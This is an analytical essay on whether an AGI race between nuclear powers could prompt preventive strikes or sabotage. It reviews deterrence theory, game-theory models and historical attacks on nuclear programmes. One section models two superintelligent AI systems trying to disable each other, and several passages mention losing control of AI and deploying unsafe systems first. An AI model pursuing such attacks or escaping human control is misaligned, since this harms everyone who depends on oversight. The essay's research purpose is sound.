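In a 1995 article, Fearon explains why a large shift in power can lead to war. In his 2025 essay for the RAND collection, he argues that AGI is unlikely to cause such a shift between states with nuclear weapons. A state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however advanced the attacker's drones or factories are. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

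Fearon compares a war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Birch's country could therefore resist demands that threatened its vital interests even if Alder's had a far larger economy and a better army.

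To escape this situation, a country with AGI would need either to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success, because the strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender can make it harder still with decoys, random movements and command systems that are cut off from outside networks. He also passes on a suggestion that, if AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could station them in large lakes.

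Missile defence faces similar problems. An opponent can overwhelm it with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or bypass it by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country. Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AGI made highly effective mind control possible, but he regards this as fanciful.

If he is right, nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to attack both by raising the cost of a strike and by letting a country that falls behind keep more of what it has. If Birch's country could expect 0.5 from a later war instead of 0.1, the best peaceful offer would be worth 1.45, and Birch's government would have no reason to fight even if the war cost nothing.

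The argument is strongest for invasion and for threats to a country's survival. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory in some cases, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A government might also fear losing its markets or its hold on its own population, and nuclear weapons offer less protection against either. Fearon expects AI to strengthen propaganda and subversion, but thinks the likely result is more distrust and division, not one country controlling another.

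Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken existing nuclear forces until the defender adapts, and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. If automated research moved a leader ahead within months, the defender might not have time to build new submarines or launchers. But the leader would also need time to turn its ideas into working weapons and train people to use them. That delay would protect the defender less against cyberattacks, which don't require new factories. Fearon argues that a cyberattack would disable a rival's command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

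Nuclear threats are also more believable in response to a large attack than a small one. If Birch's hackers corrupted a training run, few people would expect Alder's government to start a nuclear war over it. Fearon's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres than that it would sabotage them covertly.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that nuclear weapons are a reason to doubt that China or the United States would strike the other's data centres. But it suggests that either might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. It considers this especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research keeps speeding itself up. The comparison supports only part of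 the claim, because the American government accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 but did not bomb the missile sites. It blockaded Cuba and then made a deal with the Soviet Union.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

Fearon is mainly concerned with what AGI could do once it exists. In the same collection, Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before it arrives. During that period, governments know little about what their rivals can do, what they intend, or what would provoke them. When a government can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive, it tends to assume the worst and respond in kind, which alarms the rival in turn. Kreps compares this with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty.

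Kreps thinks AI makes the problem worse because much of the progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters, which are harder to count than missiles. She therefore suggests that moving to AGI quickly and openly could be safer than moving slowly in secret. Governments could monitor published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Once AGI arrived, they could use it to simulate crises and see how a rival might interpret a move before making it.

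Her proposal combines speed with openness, and the theory supports the openness more clearly than the speed. Openness addresses the problem Debs and Monteiro describe, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to attack on suspicion. Speed makes Powell's problem worse, because it leaves less time for concessions and adjustment. By this reasoning, slow, visible progress would be safest, while fast, secret progress would be most dangerous. The disagreement is about the cases in between, and whether a shorter period of uncertainty is worth a more sudden change in power.

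Brundage objects that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, open channels between their armed forces and agree on ways to build confidence. He warns that a state that believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information.

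The two essays also assume different timetables. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, the ambiguous period would be short, but there would also be little time to set up the monitoring that Kreps wants.

Openness is also hard to arrange. Kreps assumes that governments can observe a rival's general progress even if the training data and design stay private. Companies already make this difficult by keeping new models to themselves for weeks. Kreps recognises that a state disclosing its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, and that a state hoping to exploit a temporary lead may prefer secrecy. This is a serious weakness, because a rival most needs reassurance when the leader has the most to hide. Her hope that AGI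 would help governments understand each other is also untested, and she accepts that errors in such systems could contribute to escalation if leaders trusted them too much.

### What leaders actually believe

The theory shows which beliefs would make an attack rational, but not whether any government holds them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the MAIM argument into three predictions: that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that it will use sabotage to prevent this, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. A model can only take these predictions about governments' beliefs and actions as assumptions.

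Mueller gives reasons to doubt the first two. China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first if they expected to copy the results and use them better. Attacking an American project would then destroy something they hoped to learn from. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private laboratory's system. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching.

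*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders need to understand what powerful AI could do, but convincing them may make them more willing to attack. In exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response.

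Leaders also differ in what they value. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's explanations for war to rapid AI progress, notes that they may refuse to give up national autonomy even when international coordination requires it. In the worked example, a government with such leaders would count losing its independence as far worse than the 0.65 that Birch's country loses, and would give up much more to avoid it.

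If the feared loss has no limit, the calculation stops being useful, because a government would consider almost any strike worthwhile, however small its chance of success. Fearon observes that if we can imagine AGI having any power consistent with the laws of physics, the only rational policy is to try to destroy all work on it everywhere, immediately.

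## Game-theory models of AI races with sabotage

In the worked example of preventive attack, only Birch's government could strike. In practice both governments can act, and each has to guess what the other will do. Game theory studies such choices by listing the players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff from every combination of moves. A combination is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own move. A move is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the other does. Players who all choose their dominant moves can still end up with a result they all dislike.

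### A race without sabotage

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race without sabotage to find when two countries would hurry to build AGI at the expense of safety. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives *A*, while the other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller amount, *B*.

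If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, both countries' payoffs also drop by *c*, which represents the risk of a catastrophe such as losing control of the AI.

Abraham and colleagues leave these quantities as symbols. The payoffs below use invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 25% for *x*.

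| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the shared cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (70 instead of 60) or accelerates (50 instead of 30). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

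When the shared cost is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, so if both countries are holding back, neither has a reason to accelerate. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it then gets 30 instead of 10. This is a coordination game, in which the result depends on what each country expects the other to do.

In general, accelerating is dominant if

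(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is how much a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the shared cost. With the invented values, this is 0.25 × 80, or 20. Either a higher perceived risk or a better outcome for the loser can end the dilemma. If *B* rose from 20 to 70, the gain would fall to 7.5, and a shared cost of 10 would make mutual restraint stable.

Countries can also change course before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds. In each round there is a fixed chance that somebody develops AGI, and until then both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress. They can agree that both will hold back, but that if either cheats, both will accelerate from then on.

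Whether this threat works depends heavily on how close AGI is. Suppose the shared cost is 10. In a round without AGI, each country gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 3. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 78 in total and cheating about 63. If the chance is 80%, keeping it is worth about 60 and cheating about 67, because the race will probably be over before the punishment matters. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could therefore break down as AGI gets closer.

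The punishment also requires each country to notice when the other cheats. Because the model treats the two countries as equals, it describes evenly matched rivals better than a leader and a follower.

### Adding sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between the United States and China that includes sabotage. In the simplest version, which they play once, economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium both adopt a policy of sabotage.

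For example, suppose each economy grows by 4% a year if neither country sabotages the other and by 2% if both do. A country that sabotages alone grows by 5%, because it takes over markets that its rival can no longer serve, while the rival grows by 1%. Sabotage is then the dominant strategy, because it raises a country's growth from 4% to 5% if the rival doesn't sabotage and from 1% to 2% if the rival does.

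The result depends on the assumption that a country gains by damaging its rival. If a country that was the only one to sabotage grew by only 3%, perhaps because it lost a valuable trading partner, neither country would want to start.

Root then adds three complications, and each one makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable:

- AGI might produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance. This raises the price of being the only one to hold back, which could now include a country's independence as well as some of its growth.
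- The game might be repeated.
- Either side might be able to launch a pre-emptive strike. Waiting then becomes dangerous, and each government has to worry about how frightened the other one is.

The result for repetition is surprising, since Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support cooperation. Both results are possible because repetition encourages restraint only if a country can still punish its attacker. If the first successful sabotage leaves the victim too weak to respond, or lets the attacker reach AGI, the prospect of later rounds is a reason to strike early.

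In his last version, Root includes risks that both countries share, such as misuse of AGI or loss of control over it, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the growth example, any campaign of sabotage might drive both projects into secrecy and weaken their safety checks. If this harmed each country as much as losing two percentage points of growth, sabotaging alone would yield the equivalent of 3% growth instead of 5%, and mutual restraint would be stable.

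But this works only if the sabotage itself creates the danger. Barnett and Scher point out that a state might also sabotage a rival because it fears the rival is about to build an AI nobody can control. In that case, a greater shared risk gives the state more reason to attack.

### Deploying first despite a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of a potential shared catastrophe may not deter anyone. By "preemption" he means deploying AGI before a rival does. His model does not include attacks between rivals, so his result is about reckless deployment and bears on sabotage only indirectly.

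Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff between two countries. In the standoff, a first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize for winning is larger than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

The symbols have these meanings:

- *V*\* is the threshold, the smallest prize that would justify striking.
- *I* is the cost of carrying out the strike.
- π is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's weapons before it can retaliate.
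- *D* is the loss the attacker suffers if the strike fails.

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the threshold is (1 + 10) ÷ 0.9, or about 12.2. If the chance is 50%, the threshold is (1 + 50) ÷ 0.5, or 102. A larger *D* raises the threshold, which is how nuclear deterrence works. A country that does nothing avoids the war, so the prize has to make up for all the risk that a strike adds.

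For AGI, Tan lets π be the probability that the deployed system is safe and *D* the loss that each country suffers if it isn't. He assumes that if one country waits, its rival will deploy instead, and that the rival's system is just as likely to be unsafe, so waiting no longer avoids the risk. The expected loss of (1 − π)*D* is the same whether a country deploys or waits, so it cancels out. If the winner takes everything, the threshold for deploying first is *I* ÷ π.

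| Probability of success or safety | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI before a rival | Prize needed for deployment to be worthwhile in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.2 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 | 102 |

Tan calls the range between the last two columns the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect a net loss from doing so. Suppose the prize is 5 and the chance of safety is 90%. Deploying gives an expected payoff of 4.5 − 10 − 1, or −6.5, which is still better than the −10 from letting the rival deploy. As *D* grows, this region widens, because deployment becomes less worthwhile in itself while the threshold for racing stays the same.

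The conclusion depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the chance is only 50%, the average loss from waiting falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold for deploying first rises from 1.1 to 6.7. With a prize of 5, the country would now wait. *D* also affects the decision again, because waiting has a real chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than it appears. In Abraham and colleagues' table, too, the shared harm does not affect the choice of a country whose rival is sure to accelerate, because the country suffers that harm either way. Tan says that they describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already in progress. Which description fits a government's situation depends on whether it still thinks that its rival might stop.

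The effect is stronger if each side trusts its own engineers more than the other's. Suppose both governments think that their own system has a 90% chance of being safe and the other's has an 80% chance. Each would then expect to lose an average of 20 if it let the rival deploy and 11 if it deployed first, before counting any prize. Each government would therefore deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, and a larger *D* would make each more eager to do so. Tan calls this a "saviour premium".

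Sabotage isn't one of the moves, but it would be tempting given the same numbers. A government that is sure its rival will deploy a system with a 90% chance of being safe expects to lose 10 by waiting. It would accept a loss of up to 10 to stop that deployment permanently, even if it had no hope of building AGI itself.

### Why the laggard might attack first

Another model focuses on how long an attack takes to prepare, which partly determines who can attack first. Its players are two superintelligent AI systems that might try to disable each other. The leader appears first and the laggard appears later. Each can attack, defend itself or pursue other goals, and neither knows what the other has chosen. A finished defence stops any later attack, while an attack on an undefended system disables it permanently.

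If both systems need the same time to prepare an attack, and the same time to prepare a defence, the leader can beat a laggard that defends itself if

attack time < defence time + lag

A laggard that attacks can beat a defending leader only if

attack time + lag < defence time

Suppose the lag is five months, an attack takes two months and a defence takes four. The leader can attack in month 2, and the laggard's defence won't be ready until month 9. The laggard can't attack until month 7, by which time the leader's defence has been ready for three months. The laggard's attack would work only if a defence took more than seven months.

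A laggard that prepares an attack leaves itself undefended, and if the leader has been preparing one too, the leader's attack comes first. Suppose a system gets 100 by defeating its rival, 50 if both survive and 0 if its rival disables it. The laggard's attack has a 20% chance of working if launched, and its defence has a 60% chance of stopping the leader. If the laggard thinks the leader is 50% likely to attack, attacking is worth 30 and defending 40. If it puts that chance at 10%, attacking is worth 54 and defending 48. The laggard therefore strikes first only when it thinks the leader is unlikely to attack, whereas people usually expect fear to make a state strike first.

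In the model, attacking is attractive to the leader because a failed attack does it little harm, but between nuclear powers a failed attack could be disastrous. The model also leaves out bargaining, so neither system can offer the other concessions to prevent an attack.

Unlike these AI systems, Birch's country already has hackers and missiles, so being five months behind in AI doesn't delay its attack by five months. The laggard's condition therefore no longer includes the lag, and an attack that takes two months beats a defence that takes four. Fear can then make the laggard more likely to strike, especially if its government thinks an attack is more likely to work than a defence.

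Two changes to the model make attack less attractive to both sides. If neither system knows which is ahead, each has to allow for the possibility that its attack will come too late and it will need a defence. If there are many systems, an attacker has to defeat all of them to gain control. The lead in AI often passes from one American company to another, so a foreign government that wrecked one company's project might only put another in the lead.

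### Relaxing the assumptions

Much of the instability comes from assuming a single winner. In Tan's model, racing becomes less attractive if the winner has to share the prize. But with a 90% chance of safety, guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the prize only raises the threshold for deploying first from 1.1 to 2.2. The loser's share would have to reach about 48% to eliminate the suicide region. The RAND model's result is more hopeful, since a moderate improvement in what the loser gets can turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

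Winning may also be worth less than governments think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lowers the expected benefit of racing against a rival that holds back, partly because AI systems that quickly create better ones could leave no human in control. In its payoff table, a country gets 3 if neither side races and 3 if it races alone, so it gains nothing by breaking an agreement not to race. But breaking the agreement would reduce its rival's payoff from 3 to 0, so each side still has to trust the other.

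The size of the lead matters too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two unequal states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make superintelligence as safe as possible. They find four kinds of result:

- Both pause because they consider a catastrophe far worse than losing.
- Both race because each fears losing more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
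- Both would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it doesn't trust the other.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Here the harm from a catastrophe doesn't cancel out, because a leader that is far enough ahead can pause and still expect to win safely. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of experts. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. But pausing isn't always the best choice in the model, and Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a pause currently look limited.

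A large lead may alarm a rival even if it reassures the leader. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers whether China would refrain from attacking an American superintelligence project because it thought it could win the race itself. China would think so only if the race were dangerously close. If it were too far behind to hope to win, it might attack instead, particularly if tight security kept it from stealing the technology. Such security would probably also concentrate the project, so a single strike could do more damage. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that mutual restraint is in every state's interest, but in a coordination game a shared interest isn't enough to bring about restraint.

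Better information can help or harm, depending on what it reveals. Roussel and colleagues find that states race more readily when they are sure of what it takes to build superintelligence, and that some doubt makes a pause easier to sustain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a rival that sees the United States signal its intentions and then decides whether to start a preventive war. The rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries.

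Suppose Birch's government considers each of the three claims 60% likely, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all three hold is about 22%, which is below the 31% at which it would strike in the earlier example. If it considers each claim 70% likely, the chance is about 34%, and it strikes. In that case, a modest reassurance about any one claim could prevent a war.

Doubt about whether a rival is keeping an agreement has the opposite effect, because it leads to strikes on mere suspicion and makes cheating harder to punish. Monitoring reduces that doubt. Tan expects it to calm the early part of a race by showing that nobody is close to AGI. But near the end, monitoring might show a follower that it is about to lose, and the follower might then rush out an unsafe system.

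Finally, the models' results depend on how well sabotage works, which is partly a technical question. In the growth example, suppose a failed attempt leaves the saboteur with 3% growth because its victim retaliates. A country then gains from sabotaging a rival that is holding back only if the attempt is more than 50% likely to succeed.

But effective sabotage can also support restraint. In Root's model, each country sabotages the other whatever the other does, so neither can protect itself by holding back. Barnett and Scher instead describe an arrangement in which the threat of sabotage leads countries to police themselves. Suppose that, in the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone always suffers sabotage that lowers its payoff by 15. It would then get 55 instead of 70, so it would do better to hold back and get 60.

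To deter acceleration, sabotage has to be accurately targeted as well as effective. If Birch's government can't tell whether Alder's country is accelerating, it will sometimes sabotage a project that is keeping to the baseline pace. If that happens more than a third of the time, holding back is worth less than 55, and Alder's country has no reason to do it.

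## Historical attacks on and theft from rival nuclear programmes

Since 1941 governments have repeatedly had to decide what to do about a rival that might soon have nuclear weapons. Their decisions are the closest precedent for an AI race in which one side fears a large shift in power, and there are enough cases for political scientists to study quantitatively.

### When states attack, and whether it works

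*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider it if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had conflicting foreign policies.

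Their estimate for the effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95% range from about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is clearly above zero, but its size is very uncertain. Another team later reran the original code on the original data and got the same number, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't show whether other reasonable methods would give a different result.

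Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This finding may not apply to the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, because none of the targets did.

In 2011 the same two authors published a study of whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that succeeded came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the weakest legal case.

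### Soviet espionage on the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union started the nuclear age behind the United States and used theft to catch up. Several people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed secrets to Soviet intelligence. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. By late 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and its scientists copied the design for their first test in August 1949.

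In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. The spies spared it some false starts, but very little of the industrial work. The Soviet Union had the design for almost four years before it could use it, because it still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium.

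American leaders had little idea how soon their nuclear monopoly would end. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one less than two months later. Fuchs confessed to spying only in January 1950. Theft therefore has an advantage over bombing, because the leading side may not discover it until it is too late to respond.

Pakistan's nuclear programme also began with theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, stole designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan used them at its enrichment plant at Kahuta, which India later considered bombing. Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, so the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged at Natanz were derived from the same stolen designs.

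### American deliberation over China

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead of China in nuclear weapons and might have been able to stop China's programme. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending in paramilitary forces, according to a summary by the National Security Archive (2001), which collects declassified documents. American officials also discussed preventive action with Taiwan. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the options included tactical nuclear weapons.

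In June 1963 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, mentioned an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) takes this to mean a bombing, perhaps arranged with Moscow. The following month, Kennedy's envoy raised China's programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest.

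The discussion continued under President Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account of the debate.

The State Department supplied the main arguments against a strike. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study that concluded a Chinese bomb need not restrict how the United States responded to aggression in Asia. According to the study, the United States would remain far stronger even if China had long-range missiles, and China would probably keep to small border wars and support for revolutionaries. A second paper concluded that direct action would delay China by a few years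 at most. Rostow sent it to Bundy as the broad consensus of officials from several agencies (Rostow, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, 1964).

On 15 September 1964, four US officials decided over lunch whether to attack China's nuclear programme. *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964) lists them as Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and McCone, the director of the CIA. Rusk considered a Chinese test inevitable. Bundy wrote in his own memorandum, one of the key documents in Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, that they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They left open a strike if war broke out for other reasons, and also the option of approaching Moscow again.

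China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the CIA had expected the test no earlier than 1965, partly because its analysts had not realised that the plant at Lanzhou was enriching uranium for the bomb. The United States did not delay the test, but the Chinese aggression it feared did not follow, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

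### Israel's attack on Osirak

Osirak was a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful purposes, under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Israel's leaders believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

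Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the raid's pilots for making his job easier. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) note in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that France, Iraq's supplier, refused to help the Iraqi programme after the attack.

According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, the raid made matters worse by triggering a much more determined Iraqi effort to get nuclear weapons. Iraq began enriching uranium in secret and was close to being able to build a weapon when the 1991 war interrupted the effort. American bombers missed some of the facilities because the United States didn't know they existed.

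Both accounts may be right. Israel removed one route to the bomb and gave Saddam Hussein more reason to pursue another. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb overall depends on what he would have done with an intact Osirak while French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. If he would have built a bomb from its plutonium, the raid delayed him by years. If inspectors would have stopped him, and he would not otherwise have started a secret programme on the same scale, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

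### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the nearest nuclear precedent for secretly spoiling a training run. Security researchers discovered the computer worm in 2010, after it had attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, but neither government has acknowledged this.

The Stuxnet worm took over the industrial controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges. It made them spin too fast or too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iranian engineers at first blamed faulty parts and their own mistakes.

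Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010. American officials told the Times that the wider cyber campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts doubted that estimate. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found the evidence of damage inconclusive and noted that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing. She also thought Iran had become more careful, which would make another such attack harder.

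Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, though American prosecutors later accused Iranian hackers of attacking American banks. This mild response fits the earlier argument that nuclear powers risk less by sabotaging each other covertly than by bombing each other. But Iran was far weaker than its attackers, so its response is only a partial guide to what China or the United States would do.

### The strikes on Iran since 2025

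By June 2025 Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to 90%. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, reports that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Iranian and American negotiators were about to hold a sixth round of talks when the strikes began. In the terms used earlier, the strikes were preventive rather than pre-emptive.

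Israel struck first, on 13 June, and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. On 21 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, along with the complex at Isfahan. Officials then disagreed widely about how much time this had bought:

- The Pentagon's intelligence agency thought a few months, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025).
- Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that Iran could resume enrichment within months.
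- The Pentagon itself said one to two years.
- Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years".

American intelligence later settled on a delay of about six months, near the low end of the range. Before the strikes it thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards in nine to twelve, according to Mahoning Matters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, but two months of fighting did not change the estimate. The American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily reach.

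The delay is short mainly because the uranium probably survived. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, the attacks destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 working centrifuges and its only plant for turning uranium into gas, but probably left the stockpile largely intact, with much of it trapped beneath Isfahan.

How long Iran would need to rebuild is also different from how long it actually takes. In late October 2026, 16 months after the first strikes, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. Iran may be holding back because it fears another attack, or because it has never decided to build a bomb. It may also be working in secret. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’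 towards inspections* reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of its key nuclear facilities since the June 2025 war. The attackers therefore know less about Iran's programme than they did before the war.

The attackers have also faced heavier retaliation each time. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after a warning, at an American base in Qatar. In 2026 it blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and its drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. President Trump said on 22 November that he was inclined to resume strikes in the new year, according to JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026).

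In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because Iran had never fought an open war with Israel or the United States. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden others, and had enough skilled people to rebuild. Their second prediction has held up better than their first, but the reason they gave for the first had weakened by 2025, after Israel and Iran had twice exchanged direct fire.

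### How often states went ahead

The table below lists the cases in Fuhrmann's survey, with the attacks on Iran added. Each pair of countries is counted once, regardless of the number of attacks, and the attacker is named first.

| | Target without nuclear weapons | Target with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Allies–Germany, Iran–Iraq, Israel–Iraq, Iraq–Iran, United States–Iraq, Israel–Syria, Israel–Iran, United States–Iran | Iraq–Israel |
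| Considered it but held back | Egypt–Israel, India–Pakistan, Pakistan–India, Soviet Union–South Africa, United States–China, United States–North Korea, South Korea–North Korea | United States–Soviet Union, Soviet Union–China, Libya–Israel |

Eight of the fifteen pairs in the first column led to an attack. In four of those eight, the two sides were already at war. The other four are Israel's attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the American attack on Iran. So outside open war, serious consideration led to an attack in four of eleven pairs. The true share is probably lower, since governments keep many such discussions secret. Israel attacked alone or first in all four cases, so the peacetime record mostly reflects one country's policy.

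The second column is more relevant to the United States and China. The only attack in it came in 1991, when Iraq, already under American bombardment, fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant and missed. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not attack. Four cases are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit Fearon's argument that a nuclear arsenal makes an attack much less attractive.

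A target's ability to hit back seems to have mattered more than the statistics suggest, even when the target had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann writes that the United States decided against attacking North Korea and China partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. India worried about condemnation when it considered bombing Kahuta. Perhaps such fears rarely stop a government from considering an attack but sometimes lead it to cancel one at the last moment. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Kahuta and then called it off.

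In most of these cases, the attacker was trying to stop a weaker country from catching up. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a leader might be more dangerous than a follower. The Allied campaign against Germany's programme is the clearest exception, because British and American scientists feared that Germany was ahead. They learned after the war that Germany had not come close to a bomb. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as the CIA did with the Soviet Union in 1949 and China in 1964.

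Theft sped up the thief's nuclear programme by about as much as attacks delayed their targets' programmes. Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union between one and three years, and most estimates of the delay from an attack range from a few months to two years. The Soviet theft did not start a war, and the Soviet Union kept what it had stolen, whereas Israel and the United States were back at war with Iran within nine months of attacking its nuclear programme.

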